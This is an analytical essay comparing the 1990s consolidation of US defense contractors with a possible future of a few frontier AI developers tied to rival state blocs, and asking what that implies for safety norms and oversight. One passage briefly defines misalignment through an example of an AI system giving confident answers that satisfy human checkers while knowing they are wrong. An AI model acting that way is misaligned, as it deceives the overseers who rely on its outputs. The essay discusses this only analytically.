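# What defense industry consolidation suggests about safety norms under bloc-divided AI development

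## What is being compared?

Defense companies in the United States design and build weapons for essentially one customer, the federal government. At a 1993 dinner, a Pentagon official told company executives to expect far fewer firms. Mergers in the 1990s then cut the number of large aerospace and defense contractors from 51 to five, according to the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022). The remaining firms need government permission to sell their weapons abroad. Artificial intelligence may be heading toward a similar arrangement, with a handful of frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability), close ties between those companies and national militaries, and rival blocs of states that share technology internally and keep it from each other. If it does, how would those companies handle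 safety, and what can we learn about that from the defense industry's record? An answer has to cover how carefully firms build, what they tell each other and their rivals about failures, and how well governments supervise them.

People already make the comparison. In the blog essay *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, Dubach predicts that military money will do to AI companies what it did to Lockheed, only faster, and that access to classified networks and government-funded computing will play the part that mergers played in the 1990s. Bego (2026) is more cautious in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment could reshape the AI race*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House. Bego describes AI firms growing into national defense establishments and sees competing, politically aligned AI blocs as a possible result, but calls these trajectories speculative. Both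 write mainly about money and strategic position, so extending the comparison to safety still needs an argument.

### The terms

A prime contractor is a firm that contracts directly with a defense ministry for a whole weapon system and manages the suppliers below it, as Lockheed Martin does for the F-35 fighter. Some writers use the phrase much more loosely. *The ‘Shrinking’ Defense Industrial Base*, an article in a defense acquisition journal, gives a figure of roughly 50,000 American prime contractors, most of them small. That usage is close to the legal meaning of "defense contractor", which covers anyone who contracts directly with the Pentagon for supplies, services or construction (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2021). The "five primes" are only the largest: Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. Consolidation is the shrinking of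 an industry to fewer, larger firms through mergers and exits.

A monopsony is a market with one buyer. Fighter aircraft are the usual example, since they have no civilian market. Smith (2022), in *Defence acquisition and procurement*, points out that the government in such a market is often much more than a customer, since it may also pay for the research, decide which foreigners can buy, help with foreign sales and even own the company.

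Export controls require a government license before certain goods, software or technical knowledge may reach foreigners. Lockheed Martin cannot sell an F-35 to another country without Washington's approval. The American rules for weapons also cover technical data, so an engineer may need a license to send a foreign colleague a drawing of a controlled part. Export controls also strengthen the monopsony. The White House reasoned in *Strengthening the United States' Defense Industrial Base* (2026) that Washington is effectively the industry's only source of demand because it regulates the industry's foreign sales.

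A national champion is a firm that a state favors with money, orders or protection so that the country has its own supplier. Several countries can share one, as with the aircraft maker Airbus. France and Britain each planned to finance 37.5 percent of its first airliner, the A300, and West Germany 25 percent, according to American Compass' *Airbus's Industrial Flight Plan* (2023). Britain pulled out after the designers dropped the British Rolls-Royce engines, and France and West Germany then split the financing equally.

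A bloc is a group of states that share technology and restrict a rival group's access to it. The clearest current example in AI is Pax Silica, which the US State Department announced in December 2025 with eleven signatory states. The Atlantic Council, in *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*, described the initiative's aim as a coalition of trusted partners that can compete with China on the supply chains behind AI. In November 2026, ten of the partners, including India and the United States, signed a further declaration that treats protecting those supply chains as a shared task (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026).

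A safety norm is a shared expectation about testing, limits, disclosure or restraint that firms follow whether or not the law requires it. State oversight is a government's inspection, testing, licensing and punishment of firms, as distinct from its purchases from them. One difficulty is that in defense the same ministry often both oversees firms and buys from them.

### Three meanings of safety

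"Safe" can mean that a product does not fail by accident, that nobody misuses it, or that an AI system does not act against its developer's intentions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, separates these meanings by who, if anyone, intends harm.

In an accident, nobody intends the harm. The DeepMind researchers give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid, does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, and burns it out. Defense has many similar cases. Britain ordered 589 Ajax armored vehicles from General Dynamics for £5.5 billion, and trials stopped over concerns that noise and vibration were damaging the crews' hearing. By 2021, when the trouble became public, the Ministry of Defence had paid £3.5 billion. An analyst whom Smith quotes thought it rare for a vehicle so unsafe for its own crews to reach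 production, so Ajax is not typical. The defense record has the most to offer on this kind of safety, but unfortunately it is also the kind that worries the DeepMind researchers least. They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well against an AI system's mistakes as against human ones, so they leave mistakes out of their plan for preventing severe harm.

Misuse occurs when a user deliberately gets a system to do harm that its developer did not intend, such as when a hacker uses a model to help attack critical infrastructure. Weapons are meant to do harm, so in defense the issue is who holds them and how they are used. Export controls exist largely to restrict both, and their history is relevant to AI, although a thief can copy a trained model but not a fighter aircraft.

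The DeepMind team uses "misalignment" to mean that an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. For instance, the system might give confident answers that satisfy human checkers even though it has information that they are wrong. No missile does anything comparable, so the defense record doesn't help with the technical problem. It can only provide evidence about how the people involved would act, such as whether a company that found this behavior would delay a delivery, tell its customer or warn a competitor.

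Other classifications group the risks differently. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as IISD summarized it in *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, puts both unreliability and loss of control under "malfunctions". That may suit a general survey, but it makes the comparison with defense harder, because aircraft can be unreliable but cannot deliberately escape their makers' control.

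The meanings can also conflict. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think methods without this side effect are possible in principle. A system that reliably does what people want will also do what bad people want. A defense ministry that insisted on perfectly obedient AI might reduce the risk of misalignment but increase the risk of misuse, so a claim that some industry structure makes AI "safer" means little unless it specifies which risk.

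### How structure could affect safety

The number of firms and who their customers are can affect safety because they shape firms' incentives. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argues that investigators of a disaster tend to focus on the immediate cause, such as the person who misused a machine or the machine that failed, and miss the incentives that made the disaster likely. For firms in rival blocs, the most important incentives come from rivalry, dependence and secrecy.

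**Rivalry** puts pressure on firms to cut corners. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. The car's vision system detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Legislatures and courts can impose the same minimum safety standard on every firm in a country, but no authority can do that for rival states. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, who thought the United States would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage in speed. So a merger might relieve the pressure among domestic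 firms without relieving the pressure between blocs.

The Department of Defense takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that contractors perform better when they expect to compete again, and that concentration can weaken their reasons to innovate and perform. It is concerned with cost, schedule and quality more than accidents, but a firm that fears losing the next order over a bad product has a reason to be careful. Records of firms dropping a safety step because a competitor was close would support the rivalry account, as would failure rates that fell after competitors merged. Evidence against it would include sole suppliers with equally bad safety records and firms that won orders by being more reliable.

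**Dependence** means that a state cannot credibly punish a supplier it cannot replace. Three American companies made tracked combat vehicles in 1990, but by 2020 only General Dynamics did. An official who finds a dangerous fault in such a vehicle can withhold payment, but has no other domestic producer to turn to. Smith describes the dependence as mutual, since a factory that can serve only the defense ministry needs the ministry as much as the ministry needs it. The agency that should control an industry may also come to serve it, which is known as regulatory capture.

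Sources disagree about whether the government or its contractors have more bargaining power. The Aerospace Industries Association, the industry's lobby, complained in *Monopsony* (1973) that the government had wide powers to dictate terms. Acquisition Talk's *Does the DOD have monopsony power in defense markets?* (2019) presents the counterargument that foreign threats and politics largely determine how much the Pentagon must buy, and that producers still need a reason to produce, so the Pentagon cannot fully use its position as the only buyer. Both could be right at different times, because a defense ministry is probably strongest while several bidders still want the contract and much weaker a few years into production.

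If dependence on a supplier weakens oversight, we would expect states to keep buying from a sole supplier after finding serious faults, and to treat replaceable firms more harshly for similar ones. Smith's observation that governments rarely stop a major failing project fits this, but there are exceptions. In March 2021 Britain canceled an upgrade of its Warrior fighting vehicle, with Lockheed Martin as lead contractor, although the program team had expected to have spent more than £580 million by then. The Warrior's problems were delay and doubtful value for money, so the case doesn't show whether a ministry would be as firm about a danger. Oversight can also be weak for reasons other than dependence. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the biggest obstacle to good domestic regulation is usually that regulators lack resources and competence. The two explanations overlap in the British case, where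 a parliamentary committee partly blamed the army's armored vehicle failures on a lack of technical knowledge that followed the transfer of design authority to industry in the 1990s.

**Secrecy** keeps others from learning from one firm's failures. It can come from classification, export controls, or ordinary commercial confidentiality. Some of what engineers learn from a failure is also tacit knowledge, which passes between people who work together and can't be fully written down. The structure of the American defense industry may make these lessons even harder to share. By the White House's figures, companies with both military and civilian business received roughly two-thirds of Pentagon spending on major weapons before 1993, while pure defense specialists received about 5 percent. The specialists now receive 60 percent. Presumably, fewer engineers now work where they could carry lessons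 between military and civilian projects.

We would have proof that secrecy does harm if a fault that one firm or country already understood then appeared at another that had no way of knowing about it. A reporting system that worked despite classification would be evidence that it does not. Repeated mistakes alone do not settle the question. Smith reports an audit of three British nuclear construction projects that were together £1.35 billion over budget. The Ministry of Defence had repeated errors from thirty years earlier, such as starting to build before the designs were ready, and the auditors found no example of it formally recording and sharing what it had learned. But much of this was the ministry's own experience, which nobody had hidden from it. Officials and officers commonly move on after two years, and from outside it is hard to tell lessons lost this way from lessons kept secret.

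These pressures do not all affect safety in the same direction. A merger that removes a reckless competitor also removes a supplier that a government might have turned to. Having fewer firms therefore does not directly make an industry safer or less safe, and each link between consolidation and safety needs its own evidence.

### What history can establish

Historical cases can show that a mechanism is real by documenting what people in a certain position did under a certain pressure, and why. That is enough for a warning about where to look. Zwetsloot and Dafoe want historians involved in AI policy because many of them study how bad outcomes come about without anyone intending them. Their example also shows how hard such causes are to establish. Scholars still argue, a century later, over the well-known account in which Europe's railroads helped bring on the First World War because their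 interlocking timetables forced fast, all-or-nothing mobilization.

The defense record has the same weakness. The American mergers came as the Cold War ended and budgets fell, so a change in safety afterward could have several causes. Comparing defense failures with civilian ones helps somewhat, because ordinary incompetence can cause failures without an arms monopoly. Smith notes that Berlin's Brandenburg Airport opened ten years late at two and a half times its original budget. The choice of cases also matters. Airbus is the best-known European champion, but Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off* treats it as a rare success among many European failures.

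This comparison can't yield a probability. There was only one American consolidation, at most a few dozen national champions have usable records, and none of the companies involved built a product that could act against its makers. Even the industry structures are only partly alike. By Dubach's own account, OpenAI and Anthropic still get only a small part of their revenue from government work, so a government does not yet have the influence over them that it would have as their only customer.

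## Why did American defense firms merge in the 1990s, and what did the mergers change?

The American defense industry shrank after the government, its main customer, began to buy less. According to Korb's *Merger Mania* (1996), a Brookings Institution commentary, the defense budget fell by 30 percent after inflation between 1985 and 1995, and procurement, the money for buying weapons and other equipment, fell by 60 percent. Korb thought that industry spokesmen exaggerated the decline, since procurement had more than doubled in the five years before 1985. But companies had presumably built factories and hired staff to match 1985 spending, and half-empty factories are expensive to run.

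Many of these companies had also grown more dependent on the Pentagon during the boom. Mullins (2025), in *The Myths of the Last Supper*, reports that the military took 43 percent of American aircraft production in 1977 and 66 percent in 1985. In shipbuilding, the Reagan administration ended a subsidy that had let American yards compete for commercial orders, and by 1985 military work made up 93 percent of new construction and repair. When the military budget fell, these companies had few other customers. Donald Yockey, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, told executives in 1992 that mergers were inevitable and that the department would not choose winners and losers.

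### The dinner and the mergers

The better-known warning came a year later. In the fall of 1993, Defense Secretary Les Aspin invited 20 to 25 chief executives to dinner at the Pentagon. Norman Augustine, who then ran the missile and aerospace company Martin Marietta, recalled the dinner thirty years later in *The last supper*, a WBUR radio interview. After the meal, Deputy Secretary William Perry showed the guests a chart of how many companies the Pentagon could afford to keep in business for each of 16 kinds of military equipment: three companies for three of the kinds, two for six, and only one for the remaining seven. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Distillation of the Defense Industry* (1998) reports that a 1993 Pentagon study counted five makers of fighter aircraft when the country needed two, and three makers of bombers when it needed one. Aspin and Perry urged the companies to consolidate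 but let the market determine which ones survived. Augustine told a reporter the next day that it had been a last supper, and the dinner became known by that name.

The Pentagon had already agreed to help pay for mergers by then, if Augustine's dating is right. On July 21, 1993, John Deutch, Yockey's successor, wrote a memorandum that let companies bill the government for restructuring costs, such as the costs of closing plants and laying off workers when businesses combined. Deutch called this a clarification of existing rules that would save taxpayers billions in the long run. Korb called it a major change of policy, with good reason. The Pentagon's contract managers had told Deutch that they had disallowed such costs, and under the previous administration they had rejected a request from Hughes Aircraft for $112 million. The industry's trade association, which liked the policy, also described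 it as new.

Deutch did not announce the memorandum. Congress found out nine months later, when Martin Marietta tried to recover about $60 million of the $208 million it had paid for General Dynamics' space division. By mid-1996 the Pentagon had received 30 requests for reimbursement, and Lockheed Martin alone expected at least $1 billion. These figures are what companies requested or hoped to get, and Korb was arguing against the payments. At least one other number in the essay looks far too high. The essay puts Lockheed Martin's share of the Pentagon's procurement budget at 40 percent, but Air & Space Forces Magazine put the company's share of procurement dollars in 1997 at 10 percent.

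By Korb's count, military mergers grew from about $300 million in 1991 to $14.2 billion in 1993. The largest deals of the decade followed over the next four years. The dates below come from *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement* (Carril and Duggan, 2020), a study of how the mergers affected Pentagon contracts.

| Companies | Announced | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Northrop and Grumman | March 1994 | Merged, May 1994 |
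| Lockheed and Martin Marietta | August 1994 | Merged, March 1995 |
| Boeing and McDonnell Douglas | December 1996 | Merged, August 1997 |
| Raytheon, Hughes Aircraft and the defense business of Texas Instruments | January 1997 | Merged, December 1997 |
| Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman | July 1997 | Abandoned, July 1998 |

The last deal failed because the government opposed it. On July 3, 1997, Lockheed Martin announced that it would buy Northrop Grumman for $11 billion. The day before, Joel Klein, the new head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, had said it would do what it took to preserve effective competition, even if some downsizing was necessary. The combined company would have received 28 percent of the Pentagon's spending on procurement and research. Officials objected less to its size than to its position in particular markets, above all electronic warfare, which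 includes equipment for jamming enemy radar.

They also worried about vertical integration, in which one company makes both a weapon and its components. Such a company can choose its own radar for its aircraft, which takes work from outside radar makers and leaves its radar division with little reason to innovate or keep costs low. Attorney General Janet Reno said that the loss of competition would endanger "our soldiers' lives and our taxpayers' wallets." This was a safety argument of a sort, though she was worried about slower innovation rather than defective equipment. The government asked Lockheed Martin to sell some of its electronics businesses. The company refused and dropped the merger before trial. Augustine complained afterward that nobody had told the industry about a new policy, while Jacques Gansler, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, insisted that the policy had not changed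 and that consolidation should probably continue.

### What "51 to five" counts

The Department of Defense reported in 2022 that the number of prime contractors had fallen from 51 to five, but this count is easy to misread. The department cites the 2002 final report of the Aerospace Commission, a federal body, which refers to "more than 50 companies" and includes a diagram of the purchases that had produced the five remaining companies since 1980. The diagram includes parts of larger companies, such as IBM's federal systems business, and firms better known for civilian aircraft, such as Cessna.

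The number also predates the commission. In July 1998, Air & Space Forces Magazine counted 51 separate companies that had existed 14 years earlier and had since combined into five. It described nearly all of the 51 as prime contractors or major subcontractors, but its five included Litton and left out General Dynamics. *What's Left of the Defense Industry*, a later article in the same magazine, gives a count of roughly 75 aerospace companies in 1980 and five in 2001. The "51" is therefore best understood as a rough count of predecessor companies over one or two decades. It does not mean that the Pentagon could choose among 51 bidders for a fighter aircraft at the time of the dinner.

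Counts of the companies making each type of weapon are more informative, because they are closer to the choice a buyer has. Between 1990 and 1998, the number of American companies making tactical missiles fell from thirteen to three, and the number making fixed-wing military aircraft fell from eight to three. Both numbers were still three in 2020. In other categories the decline continued after 1998. Builders of surface ships, for example, fell from eight in 1990 to five in 1998 and two in 2020. The decline in aircraft makers also began well before the Cold War ended. Birkler, Bower and colleagues (2003), in *Competition and Innovation in the U.S. Fixed-Wing Military Aircraft Industry*, counted 11 prime contractors in 1960.

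The change looks smaller when measured in money. The five largest contractors received 21.7 percent of Pentagon contract dollars in 1990 and 31.3 percent in 2000, according to Carril and Duggan. The total includes spending on fuel, construction and medical services, where the big weapon makers hardly matter. Two or three firms often control the supply of a given weapon, even though the top five don't control American defense spending as a whole.

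### Did the Pentagon cause the mergers?

In the usual account, the Pentagon was mostly responsible for the mergers. AFCEA's *The Pentagon Spent Decades Consolidating the Defense Industry*, for instance, says Aspin led an effort to encourage consolidation because budgets could not sustain 51 prime contractors. Mullins, a former adviser to the deputy secretary of defense now at Vanderbilt University, thinks this account attributes far too much to one dinner.

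Part of the case is that the defense industry was already shrinking before the dinner. A think-tank study that Mullins cites estimated that the number of companies supplying goods to the Pentagon in key sectors fell from 118,489 in 1982 to 38,007 in 1987. Foreign competition was driving American manufacturers out of business then, even though military spending was high. Takeover attempts in the 1980s left Lockheed and Martin Marietta deeper in debt and more dependent on defense. The large deals had also started before the dinner. Hughes bought General Dynamics' missile division in 1992, and that November newspapers reported that Martin Marietta would buy General Electric's aerospace division. Perry's message was essentially the one Yockey had given a year earlier, although Perry encouraged what Yockey had only predicted.

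Mullins also relies on two statistical studies. Brady and Greenfield's *Competing Explanations of U.S. Defense Industry Consolidation in the 1990s* (2010) looked for structural breaks, which are abrupt changes in the pattern of a data series. It found breaks in the defense data in the early 1980s and throughout the 1990s, roughly in line with changes in the wider economy and its merger waves. Mullins quotes its conclusion that the consolidation would have occurred "with or without DoD's explicit approval." According to Mullins, Hensel's *An Empirical Analysis of the Patterns in Defense Industry Consolidation* (2007) found that defense mergers were more strongly correlated with economy-wide mergers than with Pentagon spending.

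These results make it very likely that the industry would have consolidated even if Aspin had never held the dinner. They are weaker evidence that the Pentagon made no difference. If defense firms merged at the same time as banks and telephone companies, a common cause is likely, but the timing does not show how many of the defense mergers antitrust officials would have allowed without the Pentagon's support. Military budgets also seem to matter. The Department of Defense cites a 2018 consulting study in which defense mergers averaged $10 billion to $11 billion a year while military spending was falling, against $4.5 billion a year in the nine years of growth after the September 2001 attacks. But the budget cuts of the 1990s coincided with a general merger boom, so the effects of the two cannot be cleanly separated in the American record.

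The Pentagon probably had more influence over which mergers went through, and how quickly, than over whether firms wanted to merge. Greenfield's slides on the same research, *The Changing Shape of the Defense Industry*, list two kinds of support from the department: help in the antitrust process and reimbursement of costs. Augustine recalls that when antitrust officials were making the General Electric purchase very difficult, he told Perry to get the rest of the government "with the program" if he really wanted the industry to consolidate, though he also remembers the antitrust authorities at the time as very supportive. Mullins concedes that the Pentagon's encouragement may have sped up consolidation and helped some mergers escape antitrust challenges they deserved. The failed merger of 1998 is further evidence that approval mattered, because the companies wanted the deal and the government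 stopped it.

For AI, the dispute suggests that an industry can shrink to a few firms without the government planning it, and that how officials treat actual mergers deserves more attention than what they tell executives about the industry's future.

### What the mergers changed

Before 2020, most evidence on the mergers' effects came from people with a stake in the answer. Augustine said that the merger that created Lockheed Martin had eliminated 14 million square feet of factory space and saved $1.8 billion a year, most of which would go to the government through lower prices. The Pentagon's inspector general could not verify Hughes's claim that buying General Dynamics' missile division had saved $600 million. In April 1998 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported "little evidence" so far that consolidation had harmed the Pentagon.

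Carril and Duggan, two Stanford economists, had much better data. They used records of nearly all unclassified Pentagon contracts of at least $25,000 from 1985 to 2001, including about 4.3 million awards and later contract changes. They sorted these into 97 markets by type of product or service, such as guided missiles, ships or equipment repair, and followed each market over the whole period.

To measure concentration they used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. One calculates it by squaring each firm's percentage share of a market and adding up the squares. A monopoly scores 100 × 100 = 10,000 points, and a market of ten equal firms scores 10 × (10 × 10) = 1,000. If two firms with 10 percent each merge, their contribution rises from 100 + 100 to 20 × 20 = 400, an increase of 200 points. The general rule is that a merger adds twice the product of the two shares, here 2 × 10 × 10. (Carril and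 Duggan use a scale from 0 to 1, on which 200 points is 0.02.)

Comparing concentrated markets with less concentrated ones would be misleading. If one company discovers a much better way to build an engine, it will win a larger share of the market, and the Pentagon may stop asking for other bids because nobody else comes close. Concentration would rise and competitive bidding would fall, although neither caused the other. Carril and Duggan avoided this problem by using only the change in concentration that they could predict from the mergers. They took each firm's market share in the three years before its merger and calculated how much the merger would raise the index if nothing else changed. The same merger had very different effects in different markets, as the merger of Lockheed and Martin Marietta shows.

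| Market | Lockheed's share | Martin Marietta's share | Predicted rise in index | Actual rise in the following year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided missiles | 21.62% | 4.86% | About 210 points | About 400 points |
| Research and development | 10.56% | 8.95% | About 190 points | About 300 points |
| Weapons other than missiles | 0.02% | 20.68% | About 1 point | About 60 points |

Lockheed sold almost none of the weapons in the last row, so the merger barely changed the Pentagon's choice of suppliers for them. If mergers reduce competition, it should have fallen more in bidding for guided missiles than in bidding for these weapons. Carril and Duggan made this kind of comparison across all 97 markets and the four completed mergers in the earlier table.

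They found that mergers did reduce competition. A merger of two firms with 10 percent of a market each raised the share of contract dollars that the Pentagon awarded without competition, or after receiving only one bid, by about 7 percentage points. That share averaged 42 percent. The estimate comes from comparing markets, so it does not mean that competition fell across the Pentagon as a whole. The share of all contract actions that went through competitive procedures rose from 70.5 percent in 1990 to 77.4 percent in 2000, though this includes contests with a single bidder.

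The same merger changed how the Pentagon paid. Under a fixed-price contract, the company receives an agreed sum and bears the loss if the work costs more than expected. Under a cost-plus contract, the government reimburses the company's costs and adds a fee, so taxpayers bear the loss. Fixed-price contracts give companies a strong reason to save money, while cost-plus contracts suit work whose cost is hard to predict, such as developing a new aircraft. Carril and Duggan estimated that the merger raised the share of dollars in cost-plus contracts by about 5 percentage points, from an average of 15 percent. They suspect that larger companies used their greater bargaining power to pass the risk of overruns to the government.

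Companies might have merged in markets where they already expected competition to weaken, in which case the mergers themselves might not explain these results. Carril and Duggan tested this using the failed merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which overlapped in several markets, as a placebo. If companies had chosen their mergers in anticipation of weaker competition, it should have weakened in those markets anyway, but it did not. Carril and Duggan also simulated a large number of random mergers between top contractors and checked how often these produced a statistical result as strong as the real one. This happened 4.0 percent of the time for competition and 7.6 percent for contract type, so the finding about competition meets the usual 5 percent standard and the finding about cost-plus contracts falls slightly short.

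Carril and Duggan found no sign that the mergers made weapons more expensive, although one would expect weaker competition and more cost-plus contracts to raise prices. Total spending fell in the markets that the mergers affected most, relative to others, but the data do not include quantities, so the Pentagon may simply have bought less. The Pentagon also changed and terminated contracts less often in these markets, which suggests fewer costly renegotiations. Carril and Duggan also examined 194 major weapons programs, 118 of which had a prime contractor that took part in one of the mergers. After a merger, the total cost of a program rose by 1 to 2 percent compared with the others, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. This test would miss a price increase across the whole industry, although costs did not change much in either group. The Department of Defense acknowledged in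 2022 that studies had not found a strong link between consolidation and higher program prices.

Carril and Duggan's preferred explanation is the government's buying power. The American government supplied about 70 percent of Lockheed Martin's revenue, and a company that overcharges on one program has to come back to the same customer for the next. Carril and Duggan did not test this directly, and they note that savings from the mergers could also have offset higher profit margins. If buying power is the explanation, the result may not apply to AI developers, which depend much less on government revenue.

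The study did not measure safety. It raises the possibility that a contractor with fewer competitors might keep its price the same and cut back on field testing, so the government would pay as much for a worse product. The decline in contract changes and terminations is some evidence against this, but the study describes that evidence as only partly satisfactory without systematic data on performance. The study also could not test for regulatory capture. Buying power may also protect a customer better against high prices than against skipped tests, because the customer knows the price before signing the contract but doesn't know about undiscovered faults.

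The shift toward cost-plus contracts could have led to more testing or less. A company on a fixed price saves money by skipping a test, while a company on a cost-plus contract can bill the government for the test. But the cost-plus company may also be able to bill for repairing its own mistakes, so it has less to lose from making them.

The Aerospace Commission reported in 2002 that the industry had lost more than 600,000 scientific and technical jobs in 13 years, significantly depleting its experience. Some tacit knowledge about how to build and test weapons presumably left with those workers. But budget cuts would have eliminated many of the jobs even without mergers, and the commission did not try to separate the two effects.

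## Is AI moving toward a few firms tied to rival blocs?

The AI industry has about as few leading companies as the defense industry had after its mergers, but it reached that point without a wave of mergers. By mid-2026, five American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI) were working with a federal center that tests their models, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. Meta, which makes the Llama models, would bring the American total to six. China has several companies near the frontier, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Europe's best-known developer is France's Mistral, but a June article in Fortune (2026) concluded that Europe had no real competitor to the American models. These counts are approximate because there is no agreed definition of the frontier. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA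 for AI, an NPT for AI*, thought that international rules could focus on the five to ten biggest companies in the world.

The count grows if it includes models slightly behind the best. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough computers can run and modify the model. The strongest of these open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best closed models by some months.

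### Why there are so few developers

Defense firms merged because their main customer was buying less. AI companies' sales are growing quickly, but so is the cost of staying at the frontier. Belfield estimated in 2024 that one frontier training run cost $10 million to $100 million, counting only the share of the chips' working life that the run used up, and closer to $1 billion in total. Building the cluster of computers typically cost about ten times as much as the run. If the trend continued, a single run would cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, and by 2030 the largest cluster could need 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people.

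Companies are already buying on this scale. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that Anthropic has signed agreements for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity with Amazon and another 5 with Google and Broadcom. Much of this capacity will presumably serve customers rather than train new models, so it isn't directly comparable to Belfield's cluster. But a newcomer would have to raise a lot of money to compete.

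Chip supply is even more concentrated than model supply. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies, while each of the goods covered by the nuclear suppliers' export rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Nvidia designs the leading chips in the United States, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan with machines from ASML in the Netherlands. The American bloc therefore controls who can buy the best chips, and it uses export controls to keep them from China.

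AI has had nothing like the half-empty defense factories of the 1990s, which limits the comparison. But a government that wants a second supplier may not care much whether other companies went out of business or never started.

A crash could make the two cases more alike. Bego reports that the big American cloud companies invested over $300 billion in data centers and other infrastructure in 2025, and that investors are increasingly skeptical about the returns. If private investment dried up, AI companies would have expensive computers and too few customers. Bego thinks governments might then come under pressure to prop up the market for strategic reasons. Alternatively, the industry might turn to cheaper open models, which would help smaller companies and countries.

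### How much do AI companies depend on governments?

AI developers get far less of their revenue from governments than defense contractors do. The shares below come from Dubach's essay, and the dollar amounts follow from its revenue figures.

| Company | Government share of revenue | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | 92.5% | $66 billion |
| Palantir | 53.7% | $2.4 billion |
| Boeing (defense only) | 35.8% | $24 billion |
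| OpenAI | 5% | $0.7 billion |
| Anthropic | 2% | $0.3 billion |

The figure for Lockheed Martin probably includes foreign governments, since Carril and Duggan put the American government's share at about 70 percent. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are a blogger's estimates from early 2026. Anthropic's share has probably fallen since, because President Trump ordered federal agencies in February to stop using its products after a dispute over military use. Even large errors wouldn't change the comparison. Futurum Group reports that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, including eight of the ten largest American companies.

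Investors are clearly betting on private customers rather than the Pentagon as the main source of AI revenue. PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify a valuation of $965 billion. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems in fiscal year 2026, compared with an AI budget of $1.8 billion the year before. Even if Anthropic received the whole $13.4 billion, it would cover only 3 to 4 percent of the revenue needed.

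Dubach nonetheless expects AI developers to follow the path of Palantir, a data analysis company that grew through government contracts. Palantir is an awkward example because the government share of its sales peaked at 58.2 percent in 2021 and has fallen as its commercial sales have grown.

Even so, military work is spreading through the AI industry. OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle received more than $3.9 billion in orders within three years under a shared military cloud contract. Palantir's contract for Maven, a military AI system, began at $480 million and grew to nearly $1.3 billion. Meta opened Llama to defense agencies and contractors, including Lockheed Martin, in 2024.

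These contracts are hard for either side to leave. A security clearance takes 243 days on average, and a company that does classified work needs separate staff and facilities for it. A government that has built one company's model into its classified systems will also find switching slow and expensive.

### Dependence without monopsony

A state can have a lot of power over a company without buying much from it. In June 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had judged ready for the public, because officials believed users could get around its safeguards. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly alerted them. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and didn't justify broad restrictions. Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, predicted in Fortune that the two sides would reconcile quickly and then clash again about six weeks later.

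Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the government's attitude could damage its relationships with customers and partners, according to The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026). Companies routinely list every risk they can think of there, so the warning alone would be weak evidence of this risk. The restriction on Fable 5 is much better evidence, because it affected a product that Anthropic sold mainly to private customers.

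The Cairo Review adds that developers need the government's help with chips, electricity, building permits and access to foreign markets. So dependence on the state can arise without monopsony. A defense ministry influences a contractor mostly through what it pays, but a company that gets 2 percent of its revenue from the government can give up that money and still can't give up its permission to operate. Withholding permission may also be easier than withholding payment, because officials who block a commercial release don't directly lose a weapon they were waiting for.

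### Forecasts of closer ties

Bego expects governments and AI companies to grow closer, largely for reasons other than the size of military budgets. Companies increasingly present themselves as working for national goals, a trend Bego calls "patriotic tech." Foreign governments then trust these companies less and look for domestic suppliers, which they favor in turn. Bego predicts several competing blocs beyond the American and Chinese ones, because the European Union, Israel, South Korea, Britain and Ukraine are all building defense AI industries. The forecast covers only about a year and leaves out artificial general intelligence, which Bego considered at least several years away, so a sudden jump in capability could change it considerably.

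Other writers think the American government will take control of AI companies without buying them, an approach known as soft nationalization. The United States has used most of the necessary tools in other industries. Banks must check who their customers are. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants, and the Food and Drug Administration decides whether a drug may go on sale. In 2008 the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced their chief executives, although private shareholders kept their shares. Officials could demand reports on large training runs, put inspectors in AI laboratories, license new models or choose a company's directors.

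The main argument for expecting these measures is that outright nationalization would be very difficult. Belfield points out that buying the companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would meet strong legal and political opposition. Milder controls could satisfy most of the government's security concerns with much less expense and opposition.

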